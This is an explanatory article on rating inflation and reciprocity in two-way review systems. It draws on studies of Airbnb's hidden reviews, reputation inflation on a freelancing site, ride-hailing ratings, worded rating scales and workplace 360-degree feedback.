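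The preliminary draft tests for retaliation more directly, using stays where the guest wrote second. Under open reviews, a guest was about 70 percentage points more likely to give fewer than five stars if the host's review was negative, after controlling for whether the host privately recommended the guest. Under hidden reviews, the difference almost vanished. Shared bad experiences can't explain this drop, so most of the link must come from guests reading what the host wrote. Because hosts rarely criticise guests, the estimate of how much hiding reduced the link is imprecise and could be off by about 35 percentage points either way.

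Guests also returned praise. When the host had already written a positive review, guests who couldn't read it were 3.2 percentage points more likely to give fewer than five stars than guests who could. The two groups' private recommendations did not differ, which suggests that reading the praise improved guests' public ratings but not their opinion of the stay.

However, guests who read a negative review of themselves became much less likely to recommend the listing, even in the private answer. Hiding the review removed most of this effect too. The host never sees the private answer, so it is a poor way to punish them. Some guests may have answered in anger, but others may sincerely have thought less of the stay after learning what the host thought of them. That would be outcome-induced bias, and it means the private answer isn't a perfectly independent check.

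Fear of retaliation was easier to detect among hosts. Hosts who wrote first and would not recommend the guest were about 12 percentage points more likely to include negative text when their review was hidden. Guests who wrote first were only 1.1 points more likely to write something negative in public, but the share of guest reviews that came with private feedback for the host rose from 50% to 57%. When reviews were not hidden, a host could have read a private complaint and then retaliated in a public review.

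### Why people wrote more reviews

Simultaneous reveal led Airbnb users to write more reviews, and sooner, whereas it made people rate less often in the laboratory market that tested eBay's options. Once one side had written a review, hiding it raised the chance that the other side would write one within a day by 39% for guests and 74% for hosts. Fradkin and colleagues attribute this to curiosity, because writing a review was the quickest way to read the other one. INFORMS's *New Research Highlights Motivations of Reviewers* (2021) says that users may also want others on the site to see what their counterpart wrote.

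Laboratory participants had to pay a small fee to rate, and they probably cared less about a stranger's rating of an experimental trade than hosts care about reviews of their homes.

The share of top ratings also fell more in the laboratory (7.7 percentage points) than on Airbnb (1.5). Laboratory sellers often delivered poor quality, so buyers had reason to complain once sellers couldn't retaliate, but hardly any Airbnb guests had a stay they wouldn't recommend. A site with more bad transactions might see a larger drop than Airbnb did.

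### No detectable benefit to the market

Airbnb extended hidden reviews to all users in July 2014. The share of five-star ratings then fell across the site while three- and four-star ratings became more common, as expected from the experiment.

Fradkin and colleagues found no sign that more candid reviews helped travellers avoid bad listings, though in principle they should. Guests whose stay fell under the rule hiding reviews booked about 1% fewer nights by the end of 2014 than guests in the comparison group. Allowing for chance, the true difference probably lies between 2% fewer and 0.2% more. This rules out any sizeable increase in how much a guest uses Airbnb after one stay with hidden reviews.

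The test is weaker evidence about the rule's value for the whole site. The two groups of hosts had different rules for only about two months. Airbnb showed average ratings only after three reviews and rounded them to the nearest half star, so a change of a hundredth of a star would rarely have been visible. If candid reviews made travellers trust Airbnb in general, both groups of hosts would have gained, and comparing them would not have revealed that gain. Klein and colleagues did find that eBay's buyers became more satisfied after the 2008 ban, which applied to every seller at once.

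Another Airbnb experiment shows why harsher reviews aren't necessarily more useful. Airbnb offered a $25 coupon to guests who had stayed at a listing without reviews and hadn't written one within nine days. The offer increased the number of reviews by 70% and cut the share of five-star reviews by eight percentage points. But Fradkin reports in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* that the listings got no more bookings over the following year, and that guests and listings were, if anything, less well matched. He attributes this to the paid-for reviews tracking quality less closely than voluntary ones.

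### Guests who liked their hosts

Hiding reviews barely changed one kind of dishonesty. Even when hosts could not retaliate, guests who wouldn't recommend a listing gave it four or five stars about 20% of the time. Airbnb asked guests who had not left a review why. One answer reflected rapport with the host: "I liked the host so felt bad telling him more of the issues." Others did not want to damage the host's reputation, which is closer to reluctance to harm.

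Airbnb had no record of who had chatted with whom, so Fradkin and colleagues looked for stays where contact was more likely. A guest who rents a room in the host's home usually meets the host. A guest who rents a whole flat from someone with more than three listings may never do so. But these places differ in many other ways, so the draft makes two narrower comparisons using trips from 2012 to 2014:

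- **Same address, different rental.** Some hosts sometimes let a room and sometimes the entire home. Among guests who privately would not recommend the place, those who had the whole home were 4.6 percentage points less likely to give four or five stars than those who had a room.
- **Same listing, different stage.** Some hosts started with one listing and later had several. After the host expanded, guests who would not recommend the listing were 3.2 points less likely to give it four or five stars.

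Both gaps almost disappeared among guests who would recommend the place. If rooms were simply nicer than whole homes, satisfied guests should also have rated rooms higher.

One weakness of the comparisons is that a yes-or-no recommendation doesn't show how bad the stay was. A host who takes on more properties may neglect them, so guests who wouldn't recommend one of these listings may have had a worse time and honestly given fewer stars. Most of the trips also took place under open reviews, when guests may have feared some hosts more than others. But in the group with hidden reviews, the draft shows a similar gap between occasional hosts and those with several listings, so fear probably doesn't explain all of it.

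Simultaneous reveal can't remove rapport, because a guest who enjoyed dinner with the host can feel warmly toward them without seeing the host's review. The guest also knows that the host will eventually read their review with their name on it. Collecting answers privately helps with this second problem but not with rapport.

Fradkin and colleagues estimated how often a bad stay went unmentioned in public review text, and how this would change if they removed sources of distortion one after another. They defined a bad stay as one the guest would not recommend, and estimated that about 3% of stays were bad.

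| Conditions, each added to those above | Bad stays missing from review text |
|---|---|
| Open reviews | 55.6% |
| Hidden reviews | 52.5% |
| No effect of rapport | 47.6% |
| Unhappy guests as likely to write as happy ones | 34.2% |
| Every guest writes a review | 4.6% |

Rapport accounts for roughly five points, retaliation for roughly three, and silence for roughly 43. The third row uses guests who rented entire homes from hosts with several listings to represent stays without rapport, although some of them must have met and liked their hosts. The last two rows use the coupon experiment to guess what silent guests thought, but most guests stayed silent even when Airbnb offered them money.

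Still, the small role of retaliation is credible because it fits the experiment. If fear had kept many guests from writing, hiding the reviews should have led to many more of them, but guests wrote only 2% more. In this respect Airbnb differs from eBay, where fear of sellers was a plausible reason why many buyers left no feedback.

### Reciprocity that improves the stay

High ratings in a two-way system might also be deserved. Proserpio, Xu and Zervas (2018), in *You Get What You Give*, argue that hosts and guests return each other's good behaviour as well as good scores. For example, a guest who keeps the kitchen clean may get a lift to the station. The stay is then better for both, so their higher ratings are not inflated.

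Their model makes the pleasure of a stay depend on the efforts of guest and host together:

u = (guest's effort)^k × (host's effort)^(1−k)

where k is between 0 and 1. With k at one half, u is the square root of the two efforts multiplied together. Suppose the host raises their effort from 1 to 4. With a careless guest whose effort is 1, the pleasure of the stay rises from 1 to 2. With a considerate guest whose effort is 4, it rises from 2 to 4. The same work by the host adds twice as much when the guest is considerate. Rating guests gives them a reason to be considerate, so in this model two-way rating gets more out of hosts who care about how their guests behave.

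To test this, the economists collected data on American listings whose hosts joined after July 2014, when Airbnb was already hiding reviews until both sides had written. They could not measure how much a host cared about guests' behaviour, so they used the length of hosts' reviews of guests as a proxy. Hosts who wrote reviews twice as long had ratings about 0.09 stars higher, after allowing for price, size and other features of the listing. Hosts who offered their place on fewer days of the year also wrote longer reviews and had higher ratings.

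Proserpio and colleagues reject rapport as the explanation because the advantage of occasional hosts persisted with controls for accommodation type and for whether the host had more than one listing. Those controls are crude measures of contact between host and guest. A host who writes a long, warm review may well have spent more time talking with the guest, so review length could reflect rapport as easily as reciprocity.

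The size of the effects supports their case, though. The rapport that Fradkin and colleagues measured changed about one rating in twenty among the 3% of guests who had a bad stay, far too few to raise a host's average by a tenth of a star. But satisfied guests may also turn a four into a five because they liked the host, and the comparisons of rooms with whole homes would miss this because they count four and five stars together. Neither study observed how guests and hosts behaved, or randomly removed hosts' ratings of guests to see whether complaints and damage increased, so neither can separate the two explanations.

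High ratings had financial value for hosts. A host's price rose by about 1.6% when Airbnb first displayed a five-star average, which it did after the listing's third review.

### Public and private ratings on Couchsurfing

On Couchsurfing, a site where travellers stay with strangers for free, users publicly rated their friendship with each other on a seven-point scale that ended at "best friend". They also rated their trust in each other on a six-point scale, but no other user could see the trust ratings. In *I rate you. You rate me. Should we do so publicly?*, Teng, Lauterbach and Adamic compared the two kinds of rating across about three million connections. The ratings two people gave each other had a correlation of 0.73 for friendship and 0.39 for trust.

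Teng and colleagues conclude that people adjust a public friendship rating to match the one they received. They surveyed 519 users to check whether friendship was easier to rate, and found no significant difference in difficulty. But friendship is also more mutual by nature. Two people who met through the site share that history, while a traveller may have to trust a host far more than the host trusts the traveller. Some of the difference between 0.73 and 0.39 would probably remain if both ratings were private.

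Teng and colleagues' data from Epinions, a consumer review site, avoid this problem because people answered the same question with or without their name. The researchers took one signed and one anonymous rating of other people's reviews from each of 7,484 users. The signed ratings averaged 4.76 out of five and the anonymous ones 4.01. But users chose when to sign and may have rated anonymously when they disliked a review, so signing may not account for the whole difference. On Amazon, where people rated products that couldn't rate them back, reviewers who used their real names gave almost the same average rating as those who used pen names (4.21 and 4.19).

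Couchsurfing users could also publicly vouch for someone they knew well, and when the other person was able to vouch back, they did so 70% of the time. People who vouched back had privately rated the other person's trustworthiness at 4.47 on average, compared with 4.19 among those who did not, so a returned vouch carried only a little information.

Written references were even more lopsided, with over 2.2 million positive and only 839 negative. *The Reference System*, a design page from the hospitality site Couchers, argues that guests feel they should leave a good review when someone has generously hosted them, which makes average hosts hard to tell from excellent ones. Unlike one online labour market, Couchsurfing did not also ask for private feedback, so it is unclear how many positive references concealed a disappointing stay.

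## Rising scores in a labour market that ruled out retaliatory ratings

When Airbnb began hiding reviews until both sides had written, the average guest rating fell by only about a hundredth of a star. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a website where employers hire freelancers for remote work such as programming, graphic design and data entry. The site had hidden reviews in the same way from its first day, and its scores rose for nine years. When a contract ends, the employer and the worker have 14 days to rate each other.

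Employers give one to five stars on six criteria, and the site combines them into a weighted average. The average score rose from 3.74 in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and nearly half of that increase came in 2007. Over the same period, the share of contracts that received a five rose from 33% to 85%. Scores of three or less, which had been common, almost disappeared.

Average scores also rose in four other marketplaces: a rival labour site, a home-rental site, a site for renting out a durable good, and a local service that assigns a nearby provider to each customer. All four had rules that prevented people from rating someone in response to a rating they had received.

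### Separating inflation from better work

Scores might have risen because the work got better. The site could have attracted more skilled freelancers or improved its search tools, and weak workers could have left. Filippas and colleagues first checked whether a change in the mix of users or jobs explained the rise. Scores rose similarly for first-time and experienced employers, for new and established workers, for jobs under $100 and over $1,000, and within each of the two most common types of task. They also rose whether an employer was hiring someone new or rehiring. A change in the mix therefore can't explain the trend, but work could still have improved within every group.

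To test for that, the economists needed a second measure of the same employers' satisfaction that employers had less reason to inflate. The site had created one by adding a private question to the end of its rating form: "Would you hire this freelancer again, if you had a similar project?" It told employers that neither workers nor other employers would see the answer.

| Private answer: hire again? | Share of employers | Of these, gave a public score above 4.75 |
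|---|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 65.7% | 95.7% |
| Probably yes | 19.4% | 71.3% |
| Probably not | 8.3% | 34.3% |
| Definitely not | 6.6% | 15.7% |

Among employers who would definitely not rehire the worker, 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more, about as many as gave one star (29.1%). Almost no employers publicly criticised a worker they praised in private.

Some of those four-star scores may have been honest. Skill and quality of work make up only 40% of the public score, and the rest covers availability, punctuality, communication and cooperation. If an employer gave a pleasant, punctual but weak programmer two stars for skill, three for quality and five for everything else, the score would be exactly 4.0. The 15.7% who gave more than 4.75 are harder to explain this way, because a score that high requires nearly full marks on everything.

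In June 2014 the site replaced the question with one asking employers how likely they were, from 0 to 10, to recommend the worker. Over the next nine months the average private score fell while the average public score for the same contracts rose slightly. Relative to their starting levels, the two moved apart by 3.5 percentage points. Employers seem to have become less satisfied while giving higher public scores. About 81% of those who left a public score also left a private one, and this share stayed steady, so a change in who answered doesn't explain the gap. But employers may have become stricter in private as they got used to the question, and nine months is a short period.

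Written reviews cover the site's whole history. Filippas and colleagues trained a statistical model on 1,492 reviews from the earliest quarter to predict the number of stars from the words. They then applied it to later reviews, to estimate how many stars an early employer would have attached to the same text. The actual average rose from 3.96 in that first quarter to 4.86 at the start of 2016, but the predicted average rose only to 4.25. The share of the rise due to inflation is therefore

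(4.86 − 4.25) / (4.86 − 3.96) = 0.61 / 0.90, or about 68%.

When they trained the model on 10,555 reviews from a later period instead, the share was about 57%. In a 2017 draft, Filippas, Horton and Golden put it at no less than 35–45%. The exact figure depends on the method.

It could be too low, because written praise can inflate too. One employer described a job as "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development". It could also be too high. When text only partly reveals satisfaction, a model's predictions tend to stay close to the average in its training data. If work improved, the predictions would rise too little, and some of the improvement would be mistaken for inflation.

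The economists also made a simpler comparison that didn't rely on the model. They looked for identical sentences in reviews from 2008 and 2015 and compared the star ratings. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Ratings also rose for stock praise such as "good job". Better work probably doesn't explain these increases, because employers described the work in the same words in both years.

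The scores also became less useful for telling workers apart. In 2007, differences between workers accounted for about 68% of the variation in scores within a quarter. By 2016 they accounted for about 30%, and the rest was noise, such as luck or the strictness of the employer. This calculation assumes that the spread of workers' real abilities did not change.

### A model of kind raters

If employers had always been equally reluctant to give bad scores, scores would have been high from the start. To explain why they kept rising, Filippas and colleagues built a model in which how much harm a bad score does depends on what other employers do.

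Each worker is either good or poor, and each job either succeeds or fails. The employer then gives a good or a bad score. After a success the employer always gives a good one. After a failure, three things matter:

- **Honesty.** Giving the deserved bad score brings the employer a benefit b, such as the satisfaction of telling the truth.
- **Harm to the worker.** The bad score lowers the worker's next wage by an amount Δw.
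- **The employer's share of the harm.** The employer feels a fraction c of that loss, perhaps as guilt or because the worker complains. Some employers have a higher c than others.

An employer lies about a failed job if b ≤ c × Δw.

The size of Δw depends on what the next employer infers from the score. Suppose half of all workers are good and succeed 80% of the time, while the other half succeed 20% of the time. If every employer scores honestly, 80% of workers with a good score are good, so workers with that score will succeed at their next job 68% of the time on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Only 20% of workers with a bad score are good, so their average is 32%. In the model, employers pay workers in proportion to this expected success rate.

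| Employers who are honest about failures | Expected success after a good score | Expected success after a bad score | Wage penalty Δw |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68% | 32% | 0.36 |
| Half | 56% | 32% | 0.24 |
| Almost none | 50% | 32% | 0.18 |

A bad score keeps the same meaning throughout, because only honest employers give one. A good score loses value as more failed jobs receive it. In general,

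Δw = θ(1 − θ)(q_H − q_L)² / (k − pk²)

where θ is the share of good workers, q_H and q_L are the success rates of good and poor workers, k is the share of jobs that fail, and p is the share of employers who are honest.

Now suppose b is 0.1 and c is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If everyone starts out honest, the penalty is 0.36, and only the 28% of employers with c below 0.1/0.36 would stay honest. The others start lying when they next have a failed job. As they do, the penalty shrinks and more employers are willing to stay honest, until the market settles with about 43% of employers honest. Scores rise quickly at first and then level off, as they did on the real site.

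In their verbal explanation, Filippas and colleagues argue that bad scores become more damaging as they become rarer, which pushes more employers to inflate scores. In the model above, lying instead reduces the penalty for a bad score.

They get closer to their explanation in an appendix, where some jobs end in disaster. Only poor workers cause disasters, and employers always report them. Suppose poor workers succeed on 20% of jobs, fail in an ordinary way on 70% and cause a disaster on 10%. When employers report every failure, 20% of workers with a bad score are good. When they report only one ordinary failure in ten, about 11% are, and when they report no ordinary failures, none are. In this version, a bad score does become stronger evidence of a poor worker as inflation spreads. But good scores usually lose value at the same time, so the total penalty doesn't always grow.

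The feedback loop is easiest to see with a middling score, which neither version has. In early 2007 the average was 3.74, so an employer who thought a job was decent could give it four stars and place the worker slightly above average. Between 2014 and 2016, more than 90% of contracts scored above four. The same four stars then placed the worker in the bottom tenth, and a future employer would wonder what had gone wrong. To avoid raising that doubt, an employer has to give a decent job nearly five stars. This raises the average, so the next employer has to give a slightly higher score for the same work. Scores can keep rising this way until they reach the top of the scale, even if nobody becomes any kinder.

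The loop requires raters to know what scores others usually give. *Inflation in Reputation Systems?* studied how reviewers change as they settle into a platform's community and found that newcomers were less likely to inflate their ratings, which is consistent with this requirement.

### What happened when private scores became public

In March 2015 the site announced that it would start showing each worker's average private score on their profile. It updated the average only after five new scores came in, so that workers couldn't tell which employer had given which score. The change made it possible to test why employers inflate scores.

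Workers couldn't see individual private scores before or after the change, so it should have made no difference if employers only feared retaliation. But a low private score could now keep a worker from getting jobs, which gave employers who didn't want to cause that harm a new reason to score higher.

Private scores began to rise immediately, while the tone of written reviews hardly changed. Filippas and colleagues measured the effect by subtracting from each private score the score that the written review would have predicted before the change. Across about 900,000 contracts, this difference grew by 0.13 points on the ten-point scale, or 8% of its standard deviation. In their preferred estimate, it jumped by 0.07 points and then grew by about 0.01 a month, or roughly 0.2 points in total after a year. In an earlier version of the paper, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) projected that at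 this rate the average score would reach the maximum in about seven years. That projection assumes a constant rate, whereas their own model predicts that inflation slows down.

Several other explanations are possible:

- **Better hiring.** The new score may have helped employers choose better workers. Employers would then have been more satisfied, and their written reviews should have become warmer too.
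- **Different raters.** More lenient employers may have started answering the private question. But the effect was about as large (0.14 points) when the economists compared each employer's scores before and after the change.
- **Imperfect anonymity.** A worker who had one bad job among five could guess who lowered the average. If all five employers gave the lowest score, the worker would know for certain. In the site's own surveys, some employers said they feared retaliation while others said they didn't want to harm the worker. Workers who can't retaliate with a rating can still complain or refuse to work for the employer again.
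- **Pressure from workers.** Once private scores counted, workers had a reason to ask for high ones. Kellogg Insight reports that some freelancers on another platform contact customers before a project and demand five stars as a condition of working with them.

Filippas and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out pressure from workers. This pressure might work through reluctance to harm, if a worker's request for a high score reminds the employer how much a low one would hurt. Reluctance to harm is still the simplest explanation for the immediate jump, because employers could act on it as soon as they read the announcement, without waiting for a worker to ask.

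The test doesn't show how much of the rise in public scores since 2007 came from reluctance to harm workers. Fear of complaints probably plays a larger part in public scores, because workers can see who gave them. But the test does suggest that anonymous batches are a weak remedy, since they shield raters from retaliation but a low rating can still harm the worker. A platform could remove that harm by ignoring the scores, but then they wouldn't help anyone choose whom to hire.

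Ratings of things, which can't be hurt, seem to behave differently. Filippas and colleagues cite two studies that found Amazon reviews became more negative over time.

### Ride-hailing

Passengers in Chicago gave five stars on nearly 90% of trips with UberX, Uber's standard service, in early 2017. They had good reason to worry that a lower rating would hurt the driver. A Lyft driver told BuzzFeed News, in *That Four-Star Rating You Left Could Cost Your Uber Driver Her Job*, that drivers whose average drops below 4.6 go on probation and can lose their jobs. To average 4.6, a driver needs three five-star ratings for every two four-star ones. Quartz argues that Uber and similar companies use these ratings to manage workers indirectly.

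Average ratings on ride-hailing services are high partly because some drivers avoid passengers who might score them poorly. Kellogg Insight's article reports that some drivers told researchers they cancel rides when they expect a bad rating. This raises the average without making passengers more generous or trips better.

Inflated ratings can still help a company manage its drivers. In *Service Quality on Online Platforms*, Athey, Castillo and Chandar used sensor data from Uber trips to measure how well people drove, so passengers' kindness couldn't affect the results. Drivers improved after Uber warned them about low ratings. Some of that might have happened anyway, since a warning tends to follow an unusually bad spell. But in a randomised experiment, telling drivers how they had driven also made them drive better, especially the worst performers. Uber can learn from small differences in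 ratings because it averages over many trips, but the difference between 4.8 and 4.9 is much less useful to a passenger choosing whether to get into the car.

### Buying good ratings with low prices

A seller can also earn a generous score by offering a bargain. Johnen and Ng (2023), in *Ratings & Reciprocity*, call this "ratings harvesting". Suppose a weak programmer whose work is worth $10 an hour charges $5. The client returns the favour with five stars. Later clients can't see what the first one paid, so they take the rating as a sign of skill and pay $15.

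In the 2026 version of the theory, *Harvesting Ratings*, a new seller competes with an established one over two periods. A weak newcomer can either harvest, selling at a loss to earn a good rating, or charge the same as a good newcomer, making money now but getting a worse rating. As more weak sellers harvest, buyers trust good ratings less, until the two strategies are equally profitable. If harvesting becomes too common, even a good rating no longer attracts buyers, and good newcomers stay out of the market as well.

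The theory also implies that making it easier to leave a rating can increase the number of ratings while making them less informative about quality. Customers who got a bargain become more likely to rate, which makes it more profitable to harvest ratings with discounts. Showing the price each rater paid would remove this incentive, because buyers could then see which ratings came from discounts.

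Other studies support the idea that prices affect ratings, although some estimates look too large to apply widely. *Harvesting Ratings* cites a finding that a 1% price increase lowered ratings of digital cameras by 0.36 stars out of five. If that held for larger changes, a 10% increase would lower ratings by 3.6 stars.

Harvesting probably explains little of the inflation on the labour site. Filippas and colleagues count lower prices as a genuine reason for employers to be more satisfied, so their method should attribute much of harvesting's effect to real improvement. Lower prices also can't easily explain why "terrible" work earned an extra star.

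### Changing the scale

On the labour site, raters gave more stars with the same phrase as the years passed. A platform might therefore get steadier ratings by asking for words instead of stars. Garg and Johari (2018), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems for Online Platforms*, tested this in a randomised trial on an online labour market. On a numerical scale, 80.6% of freelancers received the top score, compared with at most 35.8% on scales made of words.

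One of the six worded scales ran from "terrible" to "best possible!", and another rated the freelancer against the employer's expectations. According to Stanford Engineering's *This story is rated five stars!*, at least half of the freelancers received one of the middle answers on each scale. Employers rarely chose the lowest answers, just as they rarely give one star.

Garg's explanation is that people dislike giving negative reviews but "also don't want to lie". Five stars might only mean that nothing went wrong, so an employer can give them to an average programmer without lying, but calling that programmer the best they have ever hired would be plainly false. In terms of Filippas and colleagues' model, worded scales increase b, the benefit of honesty, and leave the harm to the worker unchanged.

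Garg and Johari also told some employers that their answer would not affect the freelancer's score, which made almost no difference to the answers. If employers had been inflating their answers to avoid harming freelancers, the assurance should have lowered them. Perhaps the employers didn't believe it, or the scale's wording had already removed most of the inflation. Still, the result suggests that worded scales work mainly by making exaggeration harder.

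Average ratings on the worded scales stayed about level during the study, but star ratings took years to inflate, and worded ratings might too. The employer who called a piece of code the best in history shows that superlatives can also lose their meaning through overuse.

Some platforms have used a coarser scale instead. *How Different Rating Systems Affect the Racial Earning Gap in Gig Work*, in The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, describes a study of nearly 70,000 ratings on a gig-work platform. Non-white workers averaged 4.72 stars and white workers 4.79, and the lower ratings led non-white workers to earn 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned. The gap disappeared when the platform switched to a thumbs up or down. When nearly everyone scores close to five, a difference of 0.07 stars can cost a worker 9% of their income. A thumbs-up scale stops customers from taking off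 a single star out of prejudice, but it doesn't let them distinguish adequate work from excellent work.

More detailed feedback can help when raters want different things. *Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2026) reports an online experiment in which participants earned money by choosing products. When all participants had the same tastes, average ratings helped them choose better products and earn more. When tastes differed, average ratings left total earnings unchanged and favoured whichever type of consumer the early ratings suited. Showing participants only the ratings from their own type restored the gains, but delaying the release of ratings did not. Similarly, an employer who cares most about speed might learn more from the ratings of other employers in a hurry than from an overall average. But filtering doesn't remove inflation, since employers in a hurry may be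 just as reluctant as others to harm a worker.

A quota on top scores addresses inflation more directly. Filippas and colleagues mention that the US Army lets senior officers rate no more than half of the officers they assess as "most qualified". A quota is harder to apply on a labour site, where an employer may hire people one at a time, months apart, and so have no group to rank.

Correcting inflated ratings may not restore lost trust. In *Market Performance and Review System Informativeness*, Louis, Markopoulos and colleagues had 144 people trade in laboratory markets for 90 rounds. A computer generated the reviews, and in some markets it gave sellers mostly good ones for the first 45 rounds, regardless of the quality they delivered. For the remaining rounds, reviews were accurate in every market. The results suggest that trust did not recover after excessive praise, though it could after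 some other kinds of inaccurate reviews.

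## Workplace feedback from managers, peers and subordinates

Colleagues who rate each other usually have to keep working together, whereas an employer on a freelancing site may never deal with a worker again after rating them. One colleague may also decide the other's pay. Many companies collect colleagues' ratings through 360-degree feedback (also called multisource or multi-rater feedback), in which an employee receives scores from some combination of their manager, peers (colleagues at a similar level) and subordinates. Feedback from subordinates to their manager is called upward feedback.

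Some companies use the ratings only to help employees improve, while others also use them to decide pay and promotion. *You Rate Me and I'll Rate You* (Artz, Deller and Leonelli, 2025) cites a 2019 survey in which 48% of companies used raters other than the direct supervisor in formal evaluations. In 57% of the companies, employees knew who their raters were.

Many workplace ratings go only one way, as when an employee asks a colleague in another department for feedback and never rates that colleague. Ratings are mutual when two peers, or a manager and a subordinate, rate each other. Fear of retaliation should affect subordinates more than managers, because a manager's low rating can cost a subordinate a raise, while a subordinate's low rating is usually averaged with others and has little effect on the manager.

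A subordinate may rate a manager higher than the manager's own boss does without inflating the rating, because the two see different parts of the job. Hoffman, Lance and colleagues argue in *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* that a rater's position systematically affects the rating. This makes it risky to treat one group's scores as the benchmark for another's. A better test for inflation is to change the rating rules and see whether the same kind of rater scores differently.

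### Subordinates who sign their ratings

Antonioni (1994) found in *The effects of feedback accountability on upward appraisal ratings* that subordinates gave their managers higher ratings when they had to identify themselves than when they were anonymous. Managers preferred to know who had rated them, while subordinates preferred to remain anonymous.

Fear of retaliation would explain why named raters gave higher ratings than anonymous ones, but so would the hope of earning a favour or embarrassment about criticising someone openly. The comparison also doesn't show which ratings were more accurate, since anonymous raters might be unfairly harsh.

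Artz and colleagues studied a European online fashion retailer where employees know who rates them, and found that subordinates gave higher ratings than other colleagues did. They attribute this to the difference in power. However, employees nominate their own raters, so managers may have picked the subordinates who liked them most.

Liking also affects ratings directly. Antonioni and Park found in 2001 that liking swayed ratings from subordinates and peers more than ratings from supervisors, according to *Leadership Perception* (Bradley, Allen and colleagues, 2019). Anonymity doesn't remove this kind of rapport, and neither do hidden reviews on Airbnb.

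Managers can be lenient even when nobody can rate them back. In *Effects of Feedback Accountability and Self-Rating Information on Employee Appraisals* (2007), business students played a supervisor rating the clerical work of a fictitious subordinate, who would not rate them in return. When the work was poor, students gave higher ratings if they expected to share their feedback with the subordinate or had seen the subordinate's self-rating, and the highest ratings when both were true. They may have wanted to spare the subordinate's feelings or avoid an awkward conversation.

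### Ratings that affect pay

Jawahar and Williams (1998), in *Where all the Children are Above Average*, combined 22 experiments in which some raters learned that their ratings would affect decisions such as pay or promotion, while others rated for research or development. Ratings that affected such decisions were higher by 0.25 standard deviations on average. Dividing by the square root of 0.60, an estimate of how reliable performance ratings are, gives

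0.25 / √0.60 ≈ 0.32.

The corrected figure is an estimate of the difference if ratings contained no random error. The subgroup results below include the same correction.

| Type of study | Increase when ratings affect pay or promotion, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Real workplaces and other field settings | 0.41 |
| Laboratory | 0.09 |
| Raters from organisations | 0.50 |
| Student raters | 0.22 |
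| Supervisors rating subordinates | 0.40 |
| Subordinates rating superiors | 0.09 |

The results varied widely. Jawahar and Williams estimate that the true effect could range from −0.46 to 1.11 across settings, so raters in some workplaces may become stricter when pay is at stake. Some subgroups are small, such as the six laboratory studies.

The larger effect among supervisors is consistent with a reluctance to harm subordinates, because a low rating costs the subordinate money and the supervisor then has to deal with a disappointed employee. Jawahar and Williams also cite evidence that managers inflate ratings to reward people they like or to encourage loyalty, which is closer to an exchange of favours. The effect may be smaller among subordinates because those who fear their manager already inflate their ratings when the ratings are used only for development, so linking the ratings to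 pay inflates them little further.

Ratings can become less informative even when their average changes little. Greguras, Robie and colleagues (2003), in *A Field Study of the Effects of Rating Purpose*, examined how much of the variation in ratings came from the person rated and how much from the raters. When subordinates rated managers for development rather than for administrative decisions such as pay and promotion, a larger share of the variation came from the managers, so the ratings distinguished better between them. Peers' ratings showed no such difference.

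In *Effects of Upward Accountability and Rating Purpose on Peer-Rater Inflation and Delay*, Beckner et al. (1998) randomly assigned 123 employees of a business information firm to be told that their ratings of peers were for administrative use or for research. Here too, the stated purpose made no difference to inflation. With only about 60 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of a third of a standard deviation.

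### Colleagues who rate each other

Few workplace studies measure whether two colleagues reciprocate generous ratings. The most direct evidence comes from Artz and colleagues' study of a retailer that introduced 360-degree ratings for about 5,000 office staff.

Each employee nominates up to 15 raters, who score the employee from one to five. The employee's supervisor can veto nominations and add other raters, and anyone can decline to rate. The supervisor reads these ratings and gives a final score of one, two or three, which a committee reviews. A final score of two or three brings a raise of 3% to 8%, and a three also brings a bonus of about two months' salary. Employees know who rated them but officially see at most the average rating, although colleagues can tell each other what scores they gave.

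Across 35,001 ratings from two years, colleagues who rated each other gave an average of 3.70, compared with 3.45 for one-way ratings. Some of that gap could come from lenient raters or strong performers having more two-way relationships. After accounting for each rater's usual scores and each employee's usual ratings, the gap was still 0.19 to 0.21 points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation.

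This remaining gap could reflect a trade of favours, but people who like each other or work well together are also more likely to nominate each other. Artz and colleagues used the supervisors' vetoes to separate these explanations. Suppose Ivan and Julia nominate each other, but a supervisor vetoes Julia as Ivan's rater. Ivan still likes Julia as much as before, but he has less to gain this year from flattering her.

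| Ratings in the second year, compared with ordinary one-way ratings | Comparing employees with similar records | Comparing each person's own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Both colleagues rated each other | +0.239 | +0.211 |
| A supervisor vetoed the return rating | +0.134 | +0.150 |
| Difference | 0.105 | 0.061 |

Between 56% and 71% of the gap remained when the return rating was vetoed, so most of it seems to come from liking, good working relationships or other reasons people nominate each other. The rest may come from an exchange of favours.

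Supervisors didn't choose their vetoes at random, which could bias the estimate in either direction. If they vetoed nominations between friends they expected to flatter each other, the exchange of favours would be larger than estimated. But supervisors vetoed fewer nominations between people who worked closely together, so the vetoed pairs may have had weaker working relationships. Employees might also flatter colleagues who they hope will rate them next year.

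The gap was largest among pairs who rated each other in both years (0.26 to 0.29 points in the second year), which is consistent with both favours and friendship. Artz and colleagues argue that these pairs expected to meet again and so had more reason to cooperate, but close friends would also keep nominating each other.

The gap was also about 0.11 points larger when both colleagues were ready for promotion and weren't competing for the same post. These pairs had the most to gain from inflating each other's scores. But the company considers people ready for promotion only if they have a good final rating, so some of these pairs may have qualified partly because they rated each other highly.

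Employees who gave a colleague a one or a two received no significant premium from that colleague, while those who gave higher scores received larger premiums. As with lost parcels on eBay, this pattern could reflect reciprocity or a shared experience that both colleagues rated honestly.

### Reciprocity compared with leniency

The retailer's figures allow a rough comparison between two-way rating and leniency. Because almost half of the ratings were two-way, a gap of 0.21 points puts a typical rating only about 0.105 points above or below the middle. A rater whose average score was one standard deviation above the norm gave ratings about 0.206 points higher. The standard deviation of all ratings was 0.775, so the approximate shares of the variation are

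two-way rating: 0.105² / 0.775² ≈ 2%

leniency: 0.206² / 0.775² ≈ 7%.

If exchanged favours explain only the part of the gap that disappeared after a veto, they accounted for less than 0.5%. The 7% for leniency is probably too low, because most employees rated only a few colleagues, so their averages are a noisy measure of how lenient they are.

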